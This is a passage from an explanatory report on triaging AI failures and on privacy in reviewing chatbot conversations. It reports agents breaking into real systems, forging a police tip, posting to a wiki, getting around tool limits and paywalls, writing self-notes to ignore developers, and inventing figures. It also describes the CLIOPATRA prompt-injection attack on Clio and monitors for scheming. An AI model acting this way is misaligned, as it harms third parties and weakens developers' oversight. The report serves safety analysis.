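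### How evenly a crash is spread over users

Khomh, Chan and colleagues (2011), in *An Entropy Evaluation Approach for Triaging Field Crashes*, added a measure of how evenly a crash is spread over users:

```
entropy = - sum over users of  p × log_n(p)
```

Here p is one user's share of the crash's reports, and n is the total number of users. A user with no reports adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 if all the reports come from one user and 1 if every user has sent the same number. With eight users and eight reports of each crash, the results might be:

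| Crash | Reports from each user | Users affected | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.67 |
| C | 5, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.52 |
| D | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

For crash C, the user with five reports contributes 0.141 and the other three contribute 0.125 each. B and C affect the same number of users, but C has lower entropy because most of its reports come from one user.

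Khomh and colleagues plotted crashes by frequency and entropy, which measures how evenly a crash is spread across users. Crashes that are both frequent and evenly spread deserve attention first, while a frequent crash with low entropy seriously affects only a small group. The researchers tested this method on ten beta releases of Firefox 4 and concluded that it classified crashes better than the Firefox team's own triage.

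The same formula works for flagged conversations if the developer can link them to accounts, but low entropy is harder to interpret there. It might mean that one person is provoking the model on purpose, or that a chatbot has confirmed one person's delusion in 30 conversations, which probably does more harm than flattering 30 people once. Low entropy is therefore a reason to look at the account's history, not to lower the case's priority.

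### When harms differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose a developer finds three kinds of misbehavior in a week's log. To compare them, the developer sets one unit of harm equal to ten minutes of lost work:

| What the model did | Cases | Harm per case | Expected harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out part of a task, so the user had to ask again | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Deleted a user's files | 40 | 300 | 12,000 |
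| Corrupted a large company's payroll records | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The single payroll failure ranks first by expected harm, with five times the total harm of the incomplete answers. It would rank last by frequency, because the incomplete answers make up 99.8% of the cases.

This order depends on a guess. Nobody knows that repairing the payroll records will take 100,000 units, or about 17,000 hours, until somebody has done it:

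| Estimated harm of the payroll case | Its place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | First |
| 15,000 | Second |
| 10,000 | Third |

The number of cases is uncertain too. One case in a week is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from one case in 40 weeks to more than five a week, so even if the harm per case is right, the expected harm could be as low as 2,500 or as high as 560,000. (Chance has little effect on the count of incomplete answers, although its prevalence estimate may have other errors.)

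The best response to so much uncertainty is to investigate the payroll case immediately. A few hours of reading and some replays might change its estimate by a factor of ten, whereas the developer would learn almost nothing from another thousand incomplete answers. So the best order for investigating cases can differ from the best order for fixing them.

The time a fix takes also matters. If the incomplete answers take two days to fix and the payroll failure takes 40, it makes sense to fix the answers first, since this delays the payroll fix by only two days. In the meantime, the developer can block the dangerous action. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after the three break-ins it disclosed in July, and briefly paused its own tests too. Frequency alone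 would not have justified these pauses, since there were only three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts.

One weakness of ranking failures by expected harm is that a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 100 billion has an expected harm of 100,000, but nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion by reading transcripts. Somebody who can ask for more evidence should judge such cases separately, because the expected harm would mostly reflect a guess about the probability.

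### The sycophancy release as a ranking error

OpenAI faced a similar choice between many mild signals and a few worrying ones before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model did well in automated evaluations. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest. But some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off.

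OpenAI relied on the favorable numbers. It completed the release on April 25 and had begun to withdraw it by April 28. In its postmortem, the company said launching was the wrong decision.

An average can hide this kind of problem. If 99% of users find the new version slightly better (+1 each) but it seriously harms the other 1% (-50 each), the average is +0.49 and the test looks like a success. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only direct warning.

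In fairness to OpenAI, the testers' warning was vague. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and testers probably have doubts about many releases that turn out fine. But even a vague doubt was a good reason to spend a few days testing for flattery, just as a single payroll failure is a reason to investigate before deciding on a repair. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B tests look good.

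### Near misses

A failure may do no damage only because something else stopped it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One was a page the Philadelphia police use to collect information about unsolved murders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a made-up tip, presenting itself as someone who might know about the case. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) explains that a spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it.

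A false tip that gets through the filter could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Grading this case as trivial because of its outcome ignores the chance that the next false tip might get through. A fairer grade multiplies the harm of a tip that gets through by the chance of this happening. If that harm is 500 units and the filter stops four out of five such messages, each attempt counts as 100 units, whether or not the filter stopped it.

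When an outcome depends on the model, replays can show how likely it was. During one of the four break-ins, an internal research model at Anthropic identified its targets as real systems and stopped immediately. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

Near misses are easy to underrate because the people handling them have usually just fixed the visible problem. In early July, for example, OpenAI's staff repaired the service that agents had taken over and let the evaluations resume.

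### Harm that cannot be undone

If a failure is reversible, the damage depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a shop whose refunds are rounded wrongly loses 10 units a day and can correct everything for 20 units. The total loss is 30 units if someone notices after one day and 320 after a month. Detecting and repairing the failure quickly prevents most of this harm.

Developers have to prevent irreversible failures, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a file, for example by making the agent ask first or by blocking the command. These failures should therefore get attention while they are still rare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* similarly makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the internal use of its models.

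Some failures are harder to reverse than they look. In two of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, agents uploaded files to public hosting services. Deleting such a file is quick, but it does not remove copies that other people may have made.

### When a case reveals a general tendency

A bug in an ordinary function can harm only the programs that call it, but a model's habits may appear in any task, so one failure may be a sign of many others. Anthropic concluded that break-ins by its models shared two tendencies. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder versions before. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical.

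A developer can test how far a tendency reaches by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behavior persists. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues to the transcript that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded the malicious package, hardly changed its behavior when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might have prevented the first attack, but the second suggests a deeper problem with the model.

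In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 80% rate is strong evidence that the original case was not a fluke. It is weaker evidence of how often the model would act this way outside such exercises, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

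Almost any failure fits a general tendency if the tendency is described vaguely enough. "The model tries too hard" would cover the payroll failure, the deleted test and the false tip, and every minor case would then seem urgent. Before moving a case up the list, the developer should use the proposed tendency to predict how the model will behave in a new situation, and test that prediction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to design new evaluations, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It noted that persistence helps such models solve hard problems but also gives them more opportunities to do something unwanted. A developer therefore can't train persistence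 away without making the model less useful.

### Severity levels

Putting a number on the harm of every case would take too long, so developers commonly use a few severity levels. If each level is roughly ten times as bad as the one below, reviewers have to agree only on the order of magnitude. But ranking cases by level ignores how many there are. A single level 3 case is handled before a thousand level 2 cases, even though the level 2 cases do more harm in total. Periodically adding up the harm within each level would correct for this.

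OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reserves its highest alert level for rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that moderate alerts went to the company's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams.

This top level seems to depend more on the kind of misalignment the model shows than on how much damage it does. An agent that honestly misreads a request and deletes a company's database may do far more damage than one that plots against its developer and fails. The plot may still deserve the higher grade, because it suggests that the model would behave badly elsewhere and hide it. But a team that looked only for scheming would be slow to respond to the deleted database, so it makes sense to give each case two grades, one for the harm and one for what the case suggests about the model.

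OpenAI's policies on the most serious risks do use damage as the criterion, although their thresholds differ:

| Document | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |

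The first document sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The second uses a lower bar because OpenAI wrote it to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Neither threshold helps sort a normal week's cases, since even the Hugging Face break-in was far below both. OpenAI has a separate response plan for actual incidents, with procedures for assigning severity and notifying the right teams.

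### OpenAI's reporting framework

A developer also has to decide which failures to make public, and a case that did little damage may still be informative. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so the direct harm was small, but the posts showed that agents were writing to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior.

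The rules followed on September 16, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Time until publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
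| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no fixed limit |

These deadlines depend on how much investigation a case needs, not on its severity. That is practical, but a break-in at another company would probably get the longest deadline, so the public could hear about minor cases first. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete, which would reduce the problem if it does so regularly.

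The framework favors disclosure even when nobody is sure how significant an incident is, as the six cases OpenAI published with it show. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries as notes for itself, and 27 of them included instructions to ignore its developer's messages. In another, a model looked for leaked passwords to online services, tried to use disposable email accounts, and invented earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. In a third, models used an internal software library as a message board. All six cases came from training or evaluations and none seems to have done much damage, so their value is in what they suggest about the models.

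OpenAI still decides which cases to publish. Employees who think the reviewers wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the process "remains internal and voluntary" but is a step in the right direction (*OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, ABC News, 2026).

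### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic took a different approach three weeks later. Instead of reporting incidents one at a time, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorted a number of them by what Claude had done:

1. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
2. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
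3. It worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token.
4. It used URL shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one, to get around the limits of its tool for opening webpages.

The tip to the Philadelphia police fits the second category. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but said that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

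Anthropic also suggests a common cause for most of these groups of behavior. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says the company calls this cause persistence, meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as instructed, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The detailed examples come from harmless tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, so they are more relevant to ordinary users than the break-ins, which all happened during hacking exercises.

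Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. But it still switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked their security and monitoring. Such a strong response is sensible if the same tendency could cause more harm next time. Anthropic also thinks clearer task descriptions might have avoided some of the failures, though it accepts that real users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

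Comparing new cases with known ones is easier than assigning a severity score, and outsiders can check whether the comparison seems fair. But judgments about the known cases can change. In July, Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures. By September, it considered them serious cases of misalignment. Ranking a new case as "less severe than the July incidents" would therefore have meant something different in each month.

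Triage also has to rank failures by the right measure. For its September assessment, Anthropic rated several aspects of the first three break-ins on a scale from green to red, based on how worrying each model's behavior was rather than the damage to the victims. Mythos 5 was the only model to get a red rating, and it got two. Opus 4.7 got one green and two yellows, even though it had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records from a real company. That company might well have ranked the break-ins differently. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was least concerned about the fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6, mainly because the model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

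### Legal deadlines

The law can move a case to the front of the line regardless of how the developer ranks it. Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, turns this into specific deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and has deadlines of its own:

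| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
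| SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |

Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Under SB 53, it starts when the developer discovers the incident or, for the 24-hour rule, the imminent danger. A developer with a backlog of unread flags could therefore meet the deadlines while people come to harm. Once it knows of a possible incident, though, it has to assess the severity within days, often before it has found the cause. The first report under the EU code can be brief for this reason, with further details to follow. Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

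California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
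- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The last situation requires no actual harm, so at least one kind of near miss is reportable by law. The other three would exclude most failures that developers have disclosed so far, including an agent breaking into a company without injuring anyone.

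The false murder tip probably didn't trigger a deadline under either set of rules, since no detective saw it and nobody was harmed. The Philadelphia police still criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

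## How much of users' data may be read to find failures?

Someone has to look at the evidence to confirm or rank a failure, and the evidence often contains private data. Software vendors have had this problem since they began collecting crash reports. They mainly deal with it by collecting very little, which is harder with conversations.

### What crash reports give away

A copy of a program's memory can contain whatever the program was working on, such as part of a letter, a password or an encryption key. Castro, Costa and Martin (2008), in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy*, demonstrated this with a small web server. They crashed it with a request whose long address contained a product, a customer's name and a credit card number. The report that Windows XP prepared included the whole request, though a programmer would have needed to know only that the address was too long.

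Private data also gets into the ordinary text fields of a report. Satvat and Saxena (2018), in *Crashing Privacy*, searched about 2.5 million crash reports that a major browser had collected over six years. The reports had been public for a time, with the fields for email addresses and logins deleted. The researchers still found about 9,000 email addresses, 600 passwords, and more than 20,000 session and token IDs, which can let a stranger into an account while they remain valid. This data was in the addresses of pages users were visiting and in their comments about the crash. Some users had typed in a password, hoping for help. The counts are estimates because the researchers used automatic searches to avoid reading the records. Private data is harder to remove from free text than from a fixed field because it has to be found first, and a conversation is almost entirely free text.

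Reports can also be intercepted in transit. In 2013 the magazine Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting Windows crash reports. According to a passage quoted in Schneier's *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information* (2017), the reports gave the agency's hackers a "welcome opportunity to spy on computers" they had selected as targets. CBS News' *Microsoft responds to report NSA snooped in Windows* describes an NSA document that parodied the Windows error message with a warning that foreign spies might intercept the information. A report can help an attacker even if it contains no password, because the program versions it lists show which known flaws a computer still has.

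### Asking for a label first

Windows Error Reporting limits what it collects by dividing each report into four exchanges:

1. The user's computer sends the bucket label and asks whether Microsoft wants more.
2. If so, the computer asks which data to send.
3. It uploads that data, usually a small memory dump.
4. It confirms that it has finished and asks whether there is a known solution.

Most reports contain only a label. According to *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, the system by default tries to collect only three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days. If 100,000 customers hit the same bug in a month, 99,997 of them send only a label. Programmers can request more dumps when three are not enough, and one team collected 100,000 for a single bucket to debug a set of hangs.

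Microsoft encrypted the other exchanges but not the label, because it considered the label free of customer data. Der Spiegel's report makes this look like a poor decision, since the label names the program and its exact version.

The user or an administrator has to agree before Windows sends any error data, and the default answer is no. Microsoft estimates that Windows XP users submitted 40% to 50% of their error reports. The share rose to 70% to 80% with Windows Vista, which let users agree once to all future reports. A company can also direct its employees' reports to its own server. Microsoft's software can't reliably recognize personal data in a memory dump, so the company limits how much memory it collects, allows staff to use the data only for debugging and improving programs, and keeps the raw files for at most six months.

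### Removing private data before sending

Researchers have tried to remove private data from crash reports on the user's machine. *Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003) altered the source code of C programs to keep sensitive data out of the reports. Satvat and Saxena proposed a filter for web addresses and comments, and *CREPE* (Satvat, Shirvanian and colleagues, 2020) later presented a complete crash-reporting system designed for privacy. *Desensitization* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2020) aimed to strip private data from the report while keeping what a programmer needs to investigate a bug or an attack.

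Castro and colleagues went further and replaced the user's data altogether. Their software replays the crash on the user's machine and records every condition the input had to meet for the program to take the same path. A solver then finds a different input that meets the same conditions, and the vendor receives only this substitute.

The web server shows how little the substitute can reveal. To reach the bug, a request has to begin with "GET" and a space, and each of the next 18 characters can be anything except a space or a line break. A character has 256 possible values, so the share of all requests of that length that meet the conditions is:

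```
share         = (1/256)^4 × (254/256)^18

bits revealed = -log2(share) = 32 + 0.2
```

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The 32 bits are the word "GET" and the space after it, which begin every such request. The report reveals only about 0.2 bits about the address, and nothing about the card number beyond that.

Castro and colleagues tried the method on real errors in five programs. The report on a crash in Microsoft Word revealed 0.2% of the bits in the user's document, and Microsoft's own text recovery tools could not extract any text from it. However, the user's computer has to record all input in case of a crash, which the prototype did not yet do. A bug that depends on timing also may not recur in the replay.

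### When the private part is the evidence

A substitute input works because the program's code determines exactly which features of the input matter. A language model has no comparable list of relevant features, because any word in a conversation can change the probabilities of the words that follow.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a certain painkiller. It says yes, although she mentioned her kidney disease 50 messages earlier. A reviewer doesn't need her name to find the mistake, but does need to see that she has kidney disease, because the answer is wrong only for someone who has it. If the conversation also mentions her age, job and town, someone who knows her may still recognize her.

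The developer could ask a model to rewrite the conversation so that it is about an invented patient with a similar illness, then replay it. If the rewrite produces the failure as often as the original does, engineers can study it without opening the original. But nobody can calculate how many bits the rewrite reveals about the original. And if the rewrite doesn't produce the failure, the rewriting may have removed whatever caused it.

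A crash report's memory dump stays on the user's computer until the user agrees to send it, while a hosted chatbot's conversations are on the developer's servers from the start. Their privacy therefore depends mostly on who may read them and how long the developer keeps them. Strict limits can make failures harder to find. In 2025, Anthropic's access rules slowed its search for three server faults.

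### Clio's privacy layers

Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by the similarity of short summaries, lets analysts study usage without opening conversations. It has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarizes a conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
3. The model that names and describes each cluster also has instructions to omit private information.
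4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain any.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 conversations. A model graded the text at each stage from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and they counted grades of 1 and 2 as private:

| Stage | Share with private information |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | about 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | about 1.5% |
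| Descriptions of clusters | none found |

This is a large reduction, but "none found" is weaker evidence than it seems. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, there were only 50 descriptions to check, and by the rule of three, up to 6% of such descriptions could still contain private information. The result also depends on the grading model, which was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But Anthropic had made the private examples by inserting details such as names and addresses, the kinds of leak the grader's designers already had in mind.

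Not all of these layers apply when Anthropic looks for abuse. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes a separate version for safety work that lets staff link results to individual accounts. That version drops the minimum cluster size and the final audit, but only a small number of authorized employees may see the results.

### An attack that uses the minimum size

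*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an outsider could learn one person's illness from Clio's published descriptions. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of possible diseases.

Say Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker sends the chatbot 49 conversations that mention the target's known details, so that Clio will probably put them in the same cluster as the target's conversation. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. Otherwise, the cluster stays at 49 and Clio discards it. The fake conversations also contain hidden instructions that tell Clio's models to copy the details and name the target's disease. The minimum cluster size is meant to hide the target among other users, but here a published description confirms that the target's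 conversation is in the cluster, because the attacker wrote the other 49.

Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset and 100 invented medical conversations as targets. With Claude models doing the summarizing, a simple text search of the descriptions found the right disease for 34% of targets, and a search by a language model found it for 39%. A model given only the age, gender and symptom was right for 22%. An attacker who answered only when a description named a disease gave answers for 17% of targets, again with Claude models, and was right every time.

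The attack gets harder as the dataset grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. A real attacker would also need many accounts to meet Clio's minimum, so the danger to any one Claude user is probably small. But privacy rules have to protect everyone, and a 2% success rate across a large number of patients would still expose many people.

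The failure of Clio's last layer, the auditing model, is more worrying. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible grade, on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness don't identify anyone. The combination was enough for the attacker, even though each of those facts is harmless alone.

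Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers and published descriptions from the pilot. Outside testers it had hired could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that these tests did not cover an outsider who plants conversations, which becomes more attractive when more people can see the results.

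### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's protections rely on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical guarantee, by adding random noise to a result so that no single record can noticeably change it. A method satisfies the guarantee if, for any two datasets that differ by one conversation and any possible result:

```
probability of the result      e^ε × probability of the result
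with the conversation      ≤         without it  +  δ
```

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy protection. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which is zero for a simple count.

To publish a count, a program can draw a whole number x at random and add it to the true value. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use this distribution:

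```
probability of x = (1 - e^-ε) / (1 + e^-ε) × e^(-ε·|x|)
```

Suppose an agent deleted a failing test in ten of a million sessions. Two settings give very different results:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the noise (standard deviation) | 1.4 | 14 |
| Range of at least 95% of published counts | 7 to 13 | -20 to 40 |
| Chance that the published count is zero or less | 1 in 30,000 | 19% |
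| Someone 50% sure that a certain session is in the data can become at most | 73% sure | 52% sure |

With ε = 1, the developer can tell that the problem exists and roughly how common it is. With ε = 0.1, the count is nearly useless, because even a behavior that never occurred would have a 19% chance of a count of ten or more.

Ten cases are therefore enough for differential privacy if the developer knows what to count. Searching for unknown problems is harder. If the developer publishes counts for 10,000 behaviors that never occurred, noise will make about 1,900 of them show ten or more cases with ε = 0.1. With ε = 1, the expected number is about 0.3. But if one session can count toward five behaviors, the program has to divide ε by five to keep the same guarantee, which raises the typical noise from 1.4 to 7.

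The guarantee also weakens for people who use the chatbot often. If it covers each conversation separately, someone with five conversations in the data has an effective ε of 5, which could allow a 50% suspicion to rise to over 99%.

### Urania

Google's Urania applies differential privacy to the whole process of clustering and describing conversations. It computes cluster centers with added noise, assigns each conversation to the nearest center, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords. This second model is never given a conversation, so no hidden instruction can make it repeat one.

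Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics it preserved from a simplified version of Clio without noise:

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest of the noisy settings to 300 at the strictest. Even at the strictest setting, a result can be 55 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it, because the ε values add up to at least 4, including 1 for the cluster sizes. At the loosest setting that factor is almost nine million, so there is practically no worst-case guarantee.

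Descriptions also become vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A judging model preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones 62% to 70% of the time, but when it graded them separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Noise can protect people better in practice than the worst case suggests. Liu and colleagues tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. Their detector had a ROC AUC of 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the version without noise, where guessing gives 0.5. With only 200 runs, chance could explain that difference. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is a harder test. With Claude models, all of its answers were right against Clio, but against Urania only 48% were right with ε = 25 and 65% with ε = 50.

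Google has since used Urania to describe what people ask its image generator to do, though its analysts could not view individual images or conversations (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). The method works well for broad trends but poorly for a new kind of misbehavior, because it may affect few people and the list may have no keyword that describes it.

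### Ten cases in a million

A minimum group size makes rare failures harder to find than noise does. If a behavior occurs in ten of every million sessions, a sample of a million contains about ten cases, and a minimum of 50 hides all of them. The developer would need about 6.2 million sessions for a 95% chance of reaching 50 cases, and more if the detector missed some cases, the cases were split across clusters, or several came from the same account.

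A large developer can easily get such a sample. At Clio's cost of about 0.05 cents per conversation, processing 6.2 million would cost around $3,000. Getting enough conversations is harder for a small service, or in the first hours after a release. With a fixed minimum, the developer also learns about a failure only after it has affected about 50 people. That delay may be acceptable when a model gives wrong train times, but not when it wipes databases.

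According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published research on how people use ChatGPT has an even higher minimum, reporting results only for groups of at least 100 users. This makes sense for describing ordinary use, which does not depend on the rarest cases. Safety work needs different rules. Anthropic's safety version has no minimum, which suggests that the company reached the same conclusion.

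### Opening single cases

One compromise is to show people only grouped results at first and let them open an individual conversation only if it is above a certain severity level. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents similarly passed only the more serious cases to a person. If a reviewer model flags 300 likely cases in a million conversations and grades 12 of them as severe, people open only those 12.

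A detector's precision therefore affects privacy as well as cost. In the earlier example where three detectors shared a weakness, people would have read thousands of strangers' conversations for no reason. Severe cases also tend to be the most private, since many concern illness, suicide or money.

Microsoft's limit of three dumps per bucket would be worth copying. If reviewers understand a failure after reading three conversations, they don't need to open a fourth. The limit wouldn't work for measuring the prevalence of a rare behavior, which requires a person or program to read a huge number of random sessions, nearly all of them harmless.

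Asking for consent avoids much of the conflict. After a flagged session, the chatbot could ask whether the developer may look at it, as Windows asks after a crash. Even a modest rate of agreement would help to find a failure:

| Share of users who agree | Chance of at least one of ten cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Users who agree to have their conversations read may differ from the rest, so the developer can't assume that the failure rate in their conversations applies to everyone. People with the most sensitive conversations would probably refuse most often. Consent is also incomplete when a conversation concerns somebody else, such as the person who received the message begging for a gift card.

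The developer could also have machines read the conversations and show people only labels. Labels from a fixed list leak less than free text, and instructions hidden in a conversation can at worst produce a wrong label. But detailed labels can still identify someone. Annamalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's research system as using five classifiers with up to 333 labels each. A label chosen from 333 carries at most 8.4 bits, so five carry up to 42, and 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Real labels reveal much less because most people share the common ones, but a rare combination may belong to a single user.

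Review by machine alone is a reasonable way to watch for known, mild failures, but it leaves nobody to notice when the machine is wrong. If a failure might lead the developer to withdraw a model, a person should read at least a few of the original conversations, with the users' consent where possible.

### Conversations the developer never sees

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their conversations. Clio excludes these accounts, and its published research covers only individual users of Claude's free and paid versions, so a failure that mainly affects agents inside large companies could be missing from the results. If the contract allows it, a detector could still check these customers' sessions while the model is answering and save only a label.

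Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave a bigger gap. When a hospital runs such a model on its own computers, the developer receives no log and may never know the model is in use there. The developer has to rely on public complaints, its own tests and reports from people who choose to send them. A locally run reviewer could work like Windows Error Reporting, by computing a label on the user's machine and asking permission to send it. The developer could then count the labels without holding the conversations.

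### Retention periods and court orders

At the end of 2025, the main chatbot developers kept consumers' conversations for these periods:

| Developer | Ordinary conversations | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Where law or security requires it |
| Anthropic | 30 days, or up to 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 2 years for conversations flagged as breaking its rules |
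| Google | 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years for conversations that human reviewers have seen |

These retention periods limit how far back a developer can search for a newly discovered kind of failure. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of Claude's break-ins, and could still investigate it because the transcript came from its own evaluations. If this had happened in a customer's conversation under a 30-day rule, the transcript would probably have been deleted by then. Keeping flagged conversations longer than others is a sensible compromise, but it preserves only the failures that a detector already recognizes.

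A court can override the developer's rules. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. That order lasted until late September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

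Users whose conversations were in that sample had no part in the dispute. Clio's grading model found private information in about 10% of Claude conversations. If the rate is the same for ChatGPT, about two million of the 20 million conversations contained some before OpenAI removed identifying details. Much of it would have been in free text, which is where Satvat and Saxena found passwords in partly anonymized crash reports.

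## How does a vendor know that a fix worked?

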